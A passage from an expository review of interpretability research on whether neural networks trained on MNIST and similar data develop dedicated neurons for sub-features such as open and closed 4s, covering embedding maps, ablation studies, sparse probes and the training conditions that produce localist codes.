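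The map may also exaggerate how separate the styles are. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) studied t-SNE, a close relative of UMAP, and proved that nobody can tell from a t-SNE map how well separated the clusters in the original data are. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change the maps that t-SNE can produce. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between two closed 4s and 4 between a closed 4 and an open one. Adding 100 makes these 101 and 104, so the styles are now barely separated, but the map can still show two distinct groups.

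Their proof doesn't cover UMAP, but *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) reports that both methods can create spurious clusters. UMAP is also partly random, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two runs with the same settings producing different maps. Carter and colleagues warn that atlases depend on the projection settings and grid size, and that it is hard to learn much from comparing two models' atlases. A cell that mixes open and closed 4s, for example, would average the two, and its synthetic image might show neither.

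The map may therefore exaggerate the gap between open and closed 4s. The grouping is harder to dismiss, because an accidental split in the cluster of 4s would be unlikely to put the closed ones together.

### Shifted digits and spare dimensions

Gilboa and Gur-Ari repeated the experiment on data with a sub-feature they controlled. They shifted each of 1,785 MNIST images sideways by every whole number of pixels from 0 to 27, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the other. The labels still recorded only the digit. Networks with 20 neurons in the penultimate layer classified 96.0 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and those with 2,048 classified 96.8 per cent correctly.

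In the wide network's map, each digit formed a ring, with images arranged by how far they had been shifted. A ring makes sense because a 28th shift would bring an image back to where it started. The narrow network's map didn't clearly show the shift. The ring is better evidence than the closed 4s because the size of each shift is known and the ring preserves the order of the shifts. It also suggests that not every sub-feature forms a separate cluster. Handwriting may vary continuously too, for example in how nearly the top of a 4 closes.

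Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, showed a similar difference. With 2,048 neurons, the map separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. With 64 neurons it did neither, although the narrow network was slightly more accurate (83 per cent against 82).

A network may represent features that its task doesn't require because its output layer uses only a small part of the space of activations, as Gilboa and Gur-Ari point out. Each of the ten scores is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations, so the scores depend on at most ten directions. A difference between open and closed 4s that is perpendicular to all ten doesn't affect the answer, so training doesn't directly push the network to remove it. The wide layer has at least 2,038 other dimensions that can hold such differences.

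The narrow layer has at least ten, however, which would be enough for three handwriting styles, so a lack of space can't be the whole reason its map shows no styles. Training may use most of a narrow layer's variation to separate the digits, or the styles may be there but UMAP doesn't separate them.

### Retraining the last layer

If a layer contains information about a sub-feature, a new output layer should be able to use it. Gilboa and Gur-Ari tested this by training networks on one task, freezing all the hidden layers, and training a new output layer for a different task. This avoids the problems with maps because the result is measured as accuracy on test images.

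In the first test, fully connected networks learned to identify how far a digit had been shifted, and the new output layer then had to identify the digit. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to 20 hidden layers of 250, with roughly the same total number of weights. Width hardly affected accuracy on the shift, but accuracy on the digit rose steeply up to a width of 784 neurons, the number of pixels, and more slowly after that. At 784 neurons, it matched that of a classifier trained directly on the pixels with no hidden layer. Narrower networks therefore made the digit harder to identify than it was from the original image, while wider ones made it easier.

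Width may not have been the cause. The narrow networks were also the deep ones, and they may have lost information over their many layers. Even a wide layer with random weights can help a new output layer, because it supplies many different nonlinear functions of the pixels. In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Gur-Ari and Neyshabur kept the number of weights constant in another way, by leaving out connections at random. They found that width mattered more than the number of weights, but they measured performance and didn't look for sub-features.

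The second test is closer to the problem of the two 4s. CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs with broad and fine labels. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained convolutional networks of different widths to sort images into three broad classes, aquatic mammals, fish and flowers. They then trained a new output layer to distinguish the 15 finer classes, such as beavers and dolphins. Accuracy on the broad classes was about the same at every width, but accuracy on the finer classes increased with width. The wider layers kept more usable information about differences within the broad classes.

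They did not train an output layer to separate open from closed 4s. Neither test shows whether the information is in single neurons, because the new output layer can use all the neurons.

### Could the wide layer still have a closed-4 neuron?

The evidence for a distributed code comes mostly from pictures of single neurons that Gilboa and Gur-Ari chose at random. If three of the 2,048 neurons were dedicated to closed 4s, looped 2s and crossed 7s, a random sample of 50 would miss all three 93 per cent of the time. With 20 such neurons, it would still miss all of them 61 per cent of the time.

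The method of drawing the pictures may also put single neurons in a wide layer at a disadvantage. The targets for the atlas images are averages of activations that real digits produced, so we would expect the results to look like digits. The target for a single neuron has every other neuron at zero, and in a layer without sparse activations, no real digit produces activations close to that. As a rough illustration, suppose that a digit activates half of the neurons equally. The cosine of the angle between its activations and the target for one of those neurons is 1/√10, or 0.32, in the narrow layer and 1/√1024, or 0.03, in the wide layer. The second value is below the minimum of 0.1 in the scoring formula, so small improvements in the angle don't raise the score. The procedure can then use any pixels that activate the neuron, whether or not they look like part of a digit.

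A neuron with an unrecognisable picture could therefore still be selective for closed 4s among real digits. To find out, researchers would have to label a set of 4s as open or closed and measure all 2,048 neurons on them. Gilboa and Gur-Ari didn't do this. They also didn't compare single neurons with random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had, so their pictures don't show that neurons are less interpretable than other directions in the same layer.

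The lack of sparsity is stronger evidence. If every neuron were dedicated to one style of one digit, each image would activate only a small fraction of the layer. Images activated more of the layer than that, so the layer as a whole can't have a local code for styles. It could still have a few dedicated neurons among many others that take part in distributed patterns.

### Which neurons are active

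Another way to study a layer is to record only whether each neuron is active, not how active it is. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, did this for MNIST networks with three hidden layers. In one network, the penultimate layer had 1,000 neurons, so each image became a string of 1,000 ones and zeros. On a t-SNE map, the strings for the 10,000 test images formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Some 4s lay in the cluster of 9s, and the network misread them. Strings from the same layer of an untrained network had no visible structure.

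They also tested how well the strings identify the digit, by finding the training images whose strings were most similar to each test image's and choosing the most common digit among them. In a network whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, this method made 158 errors in 10,000, compared with 161 for the network's own outputs. In three other networks, where neurons compete in small groups, it made 12 to 15 more errors than the outputs. The set of active neurons therefore contains nearly all the information about the digit that the network uses.

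A network could handle two kinds of 4 without a neuron for either. Neurons with zero activation contribute nothing to the next layer, and the rest pass on their weighted sums. Srivastava and colleagues therefore describe the network as a large collection of overlapping linear networks, where each image activates one of them. Open and closed 4s could activate different but overlapping sets of neurons, and both sets could lead to the answer "4". The set of neurons that each image activates becomes fairly stable early in training. In the first few passes through the training images, the average neuron switched on or off for up to 20 per cent of the images between one pass and the next. This soon fell below 5 per cent.

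Srivastava and colleagues looked only at digits, however, not at styles within a digit. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) extends the idea to other networks, including one with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, but it too tests how well the patterns identify the class. A local code would also pass such tests, because if each digit had 100 neurons of its own, images of the same digit would have nearly identical patterns.

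### Finer classes from coarse labels

MNIST's label "4" covers two ways of drawing the digit. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, gave each label two kinds of image by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 network on the five merged labels, then checked whether its last hidden layer still distinguished the original ten classes.

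Yang and colleagues found that a network still separated aeroplanes from dogs when both had the same label in training. Its activations collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster had two parts, which matched the original classes and remained after 1,000 passes through the data. There was good reason to expect the parts to disappear. When training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training images, the activations for all images with the same label tend to converge on a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, aeroplanes and dogs would produce identical activations.

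To measure this, Yang and colleagues split each of the five clusters in two with an automatic procedure that didn't use the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the layer's activations, with the ten resulting groups as its labels. It identified the original class of more than 93 per cent of the test images, nearly as many as a network trained on all ten labels. The groups had no names, so they matched them to the classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. They found the groups with t-SNE, which can exaggerate clusters, but this matters less here than for the closed 4s because they checked the groups against known labels.

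But open and closed 4s are much more alike than aeroplanes and dogs. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, which group similar things together, it separated only some of the finer classes. In one vehicle group, it separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from bicycles and motorcycles, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles, and in another group it mixed crabs with lobsters. The network's design also mattered. DenseNet, another photograph classifier, gave results similar to ResNet-18, but an older design called VGG showed no trace of the original classes within the merged ones, even early in training. A network may therefore discard the difference between two kinds of 4, and we can't tell from the results on photographs whether a digit network will.

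Yang and colleagues also studied a simpler case, in which artificial data formed several clusters and each label covered two of them. In experiments on networks with one hidden layer, the two clusters under a label were more distinct when the layer was wider. This agrees with what Gilboa and Gur-Ari found.

They also proved, for a similar network and under certain conditions, that training keeps two clusters with the same label apart. Each neuron starts with random weights, so some happen to have a positive sum for the centre of the first cluster and a negative sum for the centre of the second. With high probability, at least an eighth of the neurons are like this. For clusters that share the first label, training increases the positive sums and moves the negative ones towards zero, without changing their signs. Many neurons therefore carry the difference between the clusters, and which ones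 do depends on the random starting weights. If a digit network works in a similar way, many of its neurons would respond somewhat differently to open and closed 4s, and none would need to be a dedicated detector.

### Directions read from the weights

All of these methods start from activations. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found directions in a digit network by using only its weights. This required a different kind of hidden layer. In a bilinear layer, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together, with no further nonlinear function. The score for a digit is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and a standard technique from linear algebra (eigendecomposition) rewrites it exactly as

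score = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Here x is the input to the layer, each v is a direction, and each λ is that direction's importance. Directions with a positive λ count in favour of the digit, and those with a negative λ count against it. Each direction depends on the weights of all the hidden neurons.

Only a small fraction of the 512 directions for each digit had a λ much different from zero, and keeping only a handful reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. Many of these were recognisable when Pearce and colleagues drew them as images. The two most important directions in favour of a 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke, each at a different position, and the next two respond to its lower part. So this network has separate directions for two variants of one stroke, which is close to what a sub-feature is. When Pearce and colleagues trained networks on images shifted by up to seven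 pixels, several directions showed the same pattern, each at a different place.

For the digit 4, the most important negative direction responds to ink that would probably turn the 4 into a 9. Pearce and colleagues don't discuss open and closed 4s, but this ink may well include the stroke that closes the top. If so, a closed top lowers the score for 4, and a closed 4 needs enough evidence from other directions to offset this. The network would then have a direction that responds to the closed top because it helps tell 4s from 9s, not because it distinguishes two kinds of 4.

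The directions were also fairly consistent across training runs. When Pearce and colleagues trained the same network several times, the most important direction for a digit had a cosine of 0.8 to 0.9 with its counterpart in another run, where 1 is a perfect match. Godfrey and colleagues found less agreement between single neurons in their photograph networks, but the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

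The method produced clear pictures only with random noise added to the training images. Without the noise, the directions picked up stray pixels near the edges. Pearce and colleagues warn that a direction may combine several features. The method makes all the directions for a digit perpendicular, so if the network used two overlapping directions for open and closed 4s, the results could mix them. Because the method combines the weights of the whole layer, it also can't rule out that some single neuron responds to the closed top of a 4.

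## What happens when single neurons are removed or read alone?

Even if a neuron responds to the closed top of a 4, the network may not use it to recognise the digit. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer is active for every closed 4 and no other image, and has a weight of 0.5 to each of the ten outputs. When active, it raises all ten scores by the same amount, which doesn't change which score is highest. Removing the neuron would therefore never change the network's answer, even though an observer could use it to pick out every closed 4.

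Language models show a similar gap. Researchers often train a separate classifier on a model's activations and rank the neurons by how much they help it. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compares three ways of ranking neurons and shows that the information a classifier can read from neurons differs from the information the model uses.

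Removing the neuron is a more direct test. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes that this is hard to do with a single neuron in a brain, but it is easy in an artificial network. Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with a constant, and the result depends on which constant is used. For example, the neuron from earlier has an activation of 0 for closed 4s and 2 for everything else. Fixing it at 0 affects every image except closed 4s, while fixing it at 2 affects only closed 4s. In networks that classify small colour photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at zero did less harm than fixing them at their average. They used zero from then on, as have most later studies of digit networks.

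### Memorised labels and selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, shuffling some of the training labels for some of the networks. A network can learn a shuffled label only by memorising the image. All the networks learned their training images almost perfectly. The researchers then set neurons to zero one by one in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained with shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained with true labels. The networks trained with shuffled labels were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the activations, which disturbs every direction and not just single neurons.

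Their explanation is that a memorising network has more to store and uses more of its directions, so a random removal is more likely to affect one it needs. The same pattern appeared without shuffling. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

Robustness to removing neurons is consistent with both a distributed code and a local code with spare copies. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network trained with dropout could become robust by copying information to just enough neurons to withstand that dropout. Their results for MNIST networks trained on shuffled labels fit this explanation. The networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of neurons removed exceeded the dropout fraction used in training, and then accuracy fell quickly.

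Morcos and colleagues also tested whether more selective neurons matter more. They took MNIST networks with 128 neurons per layer, trained on true labels, removed one neuron at a time, and measured how much the error on test images grew. The rank correlation between a neuron's class selectivity and this growth in error was 0.095, where 1 would mean that the more selective of two neurons always mattered more, and 0 would mean no relation. Knowing that a neuron responded mostly to 4s was therefore almost no help in predicting how much the error would grow without it. In the photograph networks the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers.

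Part of the reason may be that the MNIST figure pools neurons from both layers. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained 50 MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Neurons in the second layer were more selective than those in the first, but Morcos and colleagues had found that removing neurons did more damage in early layers. Pooling the layers therefore mixes less selective neurons that matter more with more selective neurons that matter less, which can hide a relation that holds within each layer (Simpson's paradox).

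Amjad and colleagues removed neurons in groups, because a network with spare neurons often hardly changes when it loses one. When they ranked both layers together, selectivity was again a poor guide to importance. When they ranked each layer separately, the more selective neurons mattered more, at least in networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. Ranking layers separately probably isn't the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues had also looked at layers separately in their photograph networks and found no relation between selectivity and importance in the later layers.

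### How an average hides the damage

Overall accuracy can also hide serious damage to a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single neurons from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. One neuron responded to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The test set has the same number of images for each kind of place, so the overall drop is the average of the drops for the 365 kinds. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points.

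In the same way, average accuracy on a digit can hide a drop in accuracy on one style of writing it. The table gives an invented example with 900 test images of each digit, in which a third of the 4s are closed. Removing one neuron makes the network misread 90 more closed 4s and changes nothing else.

| Images | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed 4s | 300 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
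| All 4s | 900 | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| All digits | 9,000 | 98% | 97% | 1 |

This neuron would seem unimportant to a researcher who measured only overall accuracy. Scoring each digit separately would show that it matters for 4s, but not that the network can recognize open 4s without it.

The bed neuron was not unusual. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons individually, and for more than half of those in the same layer, accuracy on some class fell by over ten points. Chance inflates this figure somewhat, because the largest of 365 class drops will be a few points even if the neuron does nothing. To control for this, they rotated the layer's axes at random and removed the rotated directions instead, which did less damage to the worst-hit class. A neuron's selectivity predicted damage to the worst-hit class reasonably well but predicted overall damage as poorly as Morcos and colleagues had found,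 so the two sets of results are compatible.

Damage to particular classes still doesn't mean that each class has its own neuron, since the bed neuron served at least two classes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied how many neurons one class depends on by removing neurons from a VGG-16 network and testing how well it could tell ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing scores 50 per cent on this task, and the intact network scored 81.4. Removing the four most important of the 512 neurons in one layer reduced this to 64.0, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5, while accuracy over all scenes only fell from 53.3 to 52.6. With only those 20 neurons left in the layer, the network still scored 77.7 on ski resorts.

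The four neurons most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. None of these appears only at ski resorts, and the neurons that best matched a visual concept were generally important to many classes. This looks like a sparse code for scenes. A digit network organised like this might use one loop neuron to help recognise both closed 4s and 9s, so removing it would make the network worse at recognising both.

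### Removing neurons from digit networks

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, scored the damage digit by digit in a very small MNIST network. It had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and classified 94.6 per cent of test images correctly. They removed each of the 20 first-layer neurons in turn, with very uneven results:

| Neuron removed | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Digits affected |
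|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose over 80 points each; 6 and 8 about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improves by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | some of the 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | mostly 1s |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect |

Neuron 19 comes closest to a dedicated digit neuron, but removing it reduced accuracy less than removing neuron 12, which many digits share. Removing some neurons, such as neuron 3, also improved accuracy on some digits, so an average across digits can hide gains as well as losses.

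Neuron 20 is the most interesting for handwriting styles. Meyes and colleagues placed the test images on a t-SNE map according to their pixels and marked those the network misclassified after they removed a neuron. For neuron 20, most of the misclassified digits within a class lay close together. They concluded that the neuron represents features of a subset of the digits in several classes. The neuron probably matters for only some ways of writing a 1, 6 or 9. But they didn't label the styles, and a map position is only a rough guide to how someone drew a digit.

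They also removed neurons in pairs. For one pair, the network could read more than half of the 6s with either neuron missing but not with both missing. Each neuron could make up for the loss of the other, so single removals would have made both look unnecessary for those 6s. Neurons 5 and 10 did the same for 1s and 3s that lay close together on the map, which again suggests particular styles of those digits. The layer had only 20 neurons, so each had a large role, and effects this large may not occur in wider layers.

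In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues used a larger network with three convolutional layers of 64 units each and two further layers of 512 neurons. The network classified 99.0 per cent of MNIST test images correctly. Removing a small share of a layer at random made little difference, so they removed half of one layer at a time and averaged the results over 100 random selections of units. Recognition of 7s suffered most and recognition of 3s least. They suggest that the network uses more of its capacity for 7s, or that it stores 3s more redundantly. They didn't report results for crossed and plain 7s separately.

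For single neurons, Meyes and colleagues compared how active each neuron was, how selective its activity was, and how removing it affected each class. These measures identified different groups of neurons, and the researchers concluded that no single measure is enough to establish a neuron's importance. Even when removing a neuron does clear damage, there is some doubt about its importance, since it may have been only one part of a longer path through the network.

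They repeated the experiment on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters in which images with the same label can look very different. In the intact network's output layer, one such class formed a single cluster on a UMAP plot. After they removed half of the first layer, the class no longer formed one cluster, but accuracy on it fell by only 0.4 points. The removal seems to have changed how the network grouped different versions of a character, which accuracy alone can't reveal.

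### Reading a property from a few neurons

Bau and colleagues also tried the reading test on their scene network. One neuron responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only places such as airfields and hangars. In photographs from a different collection, a simple threshold on this neuron separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So training on coarse labels can produce a neuron from which an observer can identify objects the labels don't name.

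Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tried to read two properties from the same layer of a digit network. They trained the network on Colored-MNIST, a version of MNIST with red and green digits, to classify digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Ninety per cent of the low digits were red and the same share of the high digits were green, so colour was a useful but unreliable clue. They froze the network and trained two new output layers on its last 32 hidden neurons, one for the digit group and one for the colour.

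Both new layers had an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of all the weights to the error that training tries to reduce:

total = error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₂|)

A larger λ penalises weights more heavily, so many of them end up at exactly zero. Only four of the 32 neurons were still used: neurons 1, 10 and 27 by the digit layer, and neuron 14 by the colour layer. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that different neurons model different features when there are far fewer features than neurons.

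But the penalty could produce this result even if many neurons carried the colour. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1.0 for red digits and neuron B has 0.9, and both have 0 for green ones. The new layer needs a total of 1 for red. It can get this with a weight of 1 on A, which gives a penalty of 1, or a weight of 1.11 on B, which gives a penalty of 1.11. Any mixture gives a penalty in between, so the solution with the smallest penalty uses A alone, although B separates the colours just as well. A penalty on the squares of the weights would instead give A a weight of about 0.55 and B about 0.50, and the colour would appear to be spread over both.

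Statisticians know this problem from the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) analyzes a simple case with two nearly identical inputs and a third that carries different information. It proves that the lasso will most likely select one of the two first, and then the third before the remaining one. According to *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019), the lasso's choice among highly correlated inputs is fairly arbitrary and can change with small changes in the training data.

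The four neurons therefore show that a few neurons can be enough to read these properties, but the other 28 may carry them too. Li and colleagues could test this by training a new layer to identify colour from every neuron except neuron 14. If that layer did just as well, colour was not local to neuron 14. To find out whether the original classifier relied on the neuron, they would have to remove it from that classifier and check the answers for digits whose colour suggests the wrong class. Their result is also weak evidence about digit styles, because "digit" here means a group of five digits, and colour helped with the training task in a way that the difference between open and closed 4s may not.

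### Whole digits have been tested, styles have not

Researchers have measured how much removing neurons harms performance on MNIST as a whole and on each digit. No published study seems to have compared the harm across labelled styles of the same digit, such as open and closed 4s. The closest result is the clustering of errors after neuron 20 was removed.

Removing pixels instead of neurons provides some evidence on styles. *What made you do this?* (2018) looks for small sets of pixels that alone lead an MNIST network to give a digit a probability of at least 0.7. For the digit 4, these sets fell into eight clusters. The network therefore accepts several kinds of evidence for a 4, but it could process them with the same neurons or with different ones.

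*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a study of a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, shows how the missing experiment could be run. It uses boards with two empty cells that each have only one possible digit. On 1,000 such boards, fixing the neuron or neurons for one cell at their average value lowered the score of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The score for the other cell rose slightly, by 0.66. Because both cells are on the same board, general damage to the network would have lowered both scores.

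For digits, the equivalent would be to label several hundred 4s as open or closed, remove each neuron in turn, and compare the drop in accuracy on open 4s with the drop on closed 4s. Removing a dedicated closed-4 neuron would cause a large drop for closed 4s and almost none for open 4s or 9s. Removing groups of neurons would require a control like the one in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which compares removing 2,672 chosen neurons from a language model with removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers. The MNIST test set has about 1,000 4s. If a third of them are closed, a drop of three points is only about ten images, so the experiment could detect only large effects unless it used many networks or more handwriting.

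## Under what training conditions do dedicated neurons appear?

The data and the training method affect how many dedicated neurons a network develops, so finding a closed-4 neuron in one digit network wouldn't show that other networks have one. Much of the research on this comes from Bowers and his colleagues at the University of Bristol, who looked for conditions in which networks depart from the distributed codes that PDP modellers expected. Most of their networks learned artificial patterns or words, but there is some evidence for digits on dropout and the choice of training algorithm.

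### Artificial classes with a common block

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, made their own data so that they knew exactly what the members of a class had in common. Each input was a string of 500 ones and zeros from one of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 positions that held ones in every member. In the standard data, a third of the other 450 positions, chosen at random for each member, also held ones. A neuron could therefore identify a class from its block alone. With equal weights on that block and no other weights, it would receive 50 ones from a member of that class and about 17 from a member of any other.

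The networks had one hidden layer and learned to produce a different pattern over 50 outputs for each class, with half the outputs active. They all learned the task perfectly. The researchers then looked for neurons whose activations for one class didn't overlap with their activations for the others. For a neuron that is more active for its class, the measure is

gap = (lowest activation inside the class) − (highest activation outside it)

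They counted a neuron as local if the gap was above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they included neurons that were less active for one class than for everything else. Their two example neurons have gaps of about 0.12 and 0.2, so neither would meet the threshold of 0.5 that Vankov and Bowers used.

Local neurons usually made up between 0 and 10 per cent of the hidden layer. Their number peaked in layers of about 1,000 neurons, and their share peaked in layers of about 500. Gale, Martin and Bowers suggest that local neurons use limited capacity efficiently, and that this efficiency is unnecessary in a very wide layer.

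Networks developed more local neurons when there were fewer examples per class, and many more when random 1s filled only a ninth of the positions outside the block. They developed fewer as the researchers changed more of the block's 1s to 0s at random, and none when about 40 per cent were missing. The block was still easy to detect at that point, because 60 per cent of its positions held 1s, compared with 33 per cent elsewhere.

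Handwriting is more like the damaged block than the intact one, because two people rarely close a 4 on exactly the same pixels. A layer that takes pixels directly as input would therefore be unlikely to develop a closed-4 neuron. Gale, Martin and Bowers expect local codes to be more likely in the middle and higher layers of deep networks, where earlier layers have already turned variable inputs into more consistent features. But they don't expect them in the last hidden layer. When they replaced the 50 outputs with ten, one per class as in ordinary digit networks, the number of local neurons in the hidden layer fell drastically. This changed the number of outputs as well as the code, so the code may not explain the whole drop.

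These results are about neurons for whole classes. The artificial classes had no subtypes, so the experiment couldn't produce an equivalent of the closed 4.

Vankov and Bowers had tried similar networks a year earlier and found no local neurons for random patterns, even when they lowered the threshold to 0.3, whether every pattern had its own target output or ten related patterns shared one. The later study may have found some because of its fixed block or its looser threshold. Vankov and Bowers did find local neurons in a network with 500 hidden neurons trained on 400 photographs of 40 people. An average of six local codes for particular people appeared when all ten photographs of a person had the same target, but none appeared when each photograph had its own.

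The first of these two networks is more like a digit classifier, since it also learned one answer for many varied images. Its local neurons matched the categories in its training targets and nothing finer. By analogy, a digit network would be more likely to have a neuron for all 4s than one for closed 4s. But the analogy is loose, because a handwriting style covers hundreds of images, while the only finer category here was a single photograph. Vankov and Bowers say they have no good explanation for why the photographs led to local neurons and the random patterns didn't.

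### Holding several words at once

The explanation is clearer for some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and feed their hidden activations back in at each step. If such a network has to remember several items, their patterns overlap in the hidden layer, and it may become impossible to tell which items produced the mixture. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe.

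The invented codes for four digit styles in the first section illustrate this. Suppose a network has to hold three of the styles at once, and a neuron is active if any of the three activates it. With the dense code, any three styles activate all six neurons, so it is impossible to tell from the activity which style is missing. The local code gives each style its own dedicated neuron, so each set of three produces a different pattern. The open 4, closed 4 and crossed 7 together give 111000, and replacing the crossed 7 with the looped 2 gives 110100.

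"Superposition" means something different here than in the rest of the text. Elsewhere it means that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, which works best when few of those features occur together. The superposition catastrophe comes from several items being active at the same time, and it can arise even if the layer has more neurons than items.

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers and his colleagues tested whether this difficulty leads to dedicated neurons. Their recurrent network learned to hold several words at once and developed local neurons for letters and for whole words. It developed more local neurons when it had to hold more words. Bowers (2017) reports in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* that one of the network's 200 hidden neurons responded selectively to the word "cot".

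A follow-up study varied the vocabulary as well. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, used 1,000 possible three-letter words, each made from one of ten opening consonants, ten vowels and ten final consonants. The network had 200 hidden neurons and learned either 30 or 300 of the words, which it saw either one at a time or in lists of up to nine that it had to repeat in order. Local neurons appeared in only one of the four combinations:

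| | 30 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | none | none |
| Lists of words | none | 14 letter neurons with a gap above 0.5 |

At a looser threshold of 0.1, the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary had 33 selective neurons, which covered 23 of the 30 letters. Repeating the experiment five times gave the same pattern, with an average of 12.4 neurons above the stricter threshold.

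According to Bowers and colleagues, the two vocabularies gave different results because a network that knows only 30 words can guess which of them probably produced a mixture. Guessing fails with 300 words because too many combinations fit. It also fails for new words, and the network trained on lists from the small vocabulary could hardly repeat any. The network with letter neurons repeated new words almost as well as familiar ones. This counts against the common argument that networks need distributed codes to generalise.

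Shrinking the hidden layer slowed learning but did not make neurons more selective. To test whether the network had developed local neurons simply because its task was hard, the researchers trained networks on single words and cut the hidden layer from 200 neurons to 100, 50, 25 and finally 10. The smallest network needed 10 million training trials, but none of the networks developed a neuron with a gap above 0.5.

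Removing a letter neuron made the network fail, on average, on about a quarter of the words containing that letter and almost none of the others, but the effect varied between neurons. Two neurons were more active for the letter "i". Removing one made the network fail on every word with an "i", while removing the other made no difference, although its gap was 0.99, close to the maximum. The letters "x" and "z" each had a single selective neuron, and removing it also made no difference, so the network must have represented those letters in some other way too.

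A digit network faces much less of this pressure, because it processes one image at a time and gives one answer. The network that developed letter neurons also had one input neuron for each letter in each position, so a hidden neuron could become a letter detector by copying a single input. A digit network can't detect whether a 4 is closed this way, because that depends on more than one pixel.

There is also some doubt that the superposition catastrophe explains dedicated neurons. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Bristol, reports that increasing the potential for a superposition catastrophe did not increase the number of highly selective neurons. Selectivity was higher when inputs were assigned to classes more systematically, with similar inputs in the same class, and lower when the assignment was more arbitrary. This fits the results with the damaged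 blocks. I would therefore put more weight on the structure of the data than on the superposition catastrophe as a reason to expect dedicated neurons in a digit network.

### Silencing neurons during training

Dropout, which silences random neurons at each training step, could encourage dedicated neurons in any network. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced the method and tested it on MNIST. Because dropout often removes the neighbours that would correct a neuron's errors, each neuron has to be useful in many different combinations. Dropout also acts on individual neurons rather than arbitrary directions, which gives the neurons' own axes a special role, as the nonlinear function does.

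Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) compared MNIST autoencoders trained with and without dropout. Both reproduced new digits about equally well. Single hidden neurons seemed to detect strokes, edges and spots in particular parts of the image when trained with dropout, but did not seem to detect anything meaningful on their own when trained without it.

This is the most direct evidence that a training method can make the neurons of a digit network more interpretable, but it relies on pictures of the weights, which can mislead. A stroke detector also isn't necessarily a style detector. And an autoencoder has to redraw the closed top, which gives it a reason to represent that feature that a classifier doesn't have.

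Gale, Martin and Bowers measured the effect of dropout on their artificial classes by training more than 200 networks at each level:

| Neurons silenced at each step | Average number of local neurons | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

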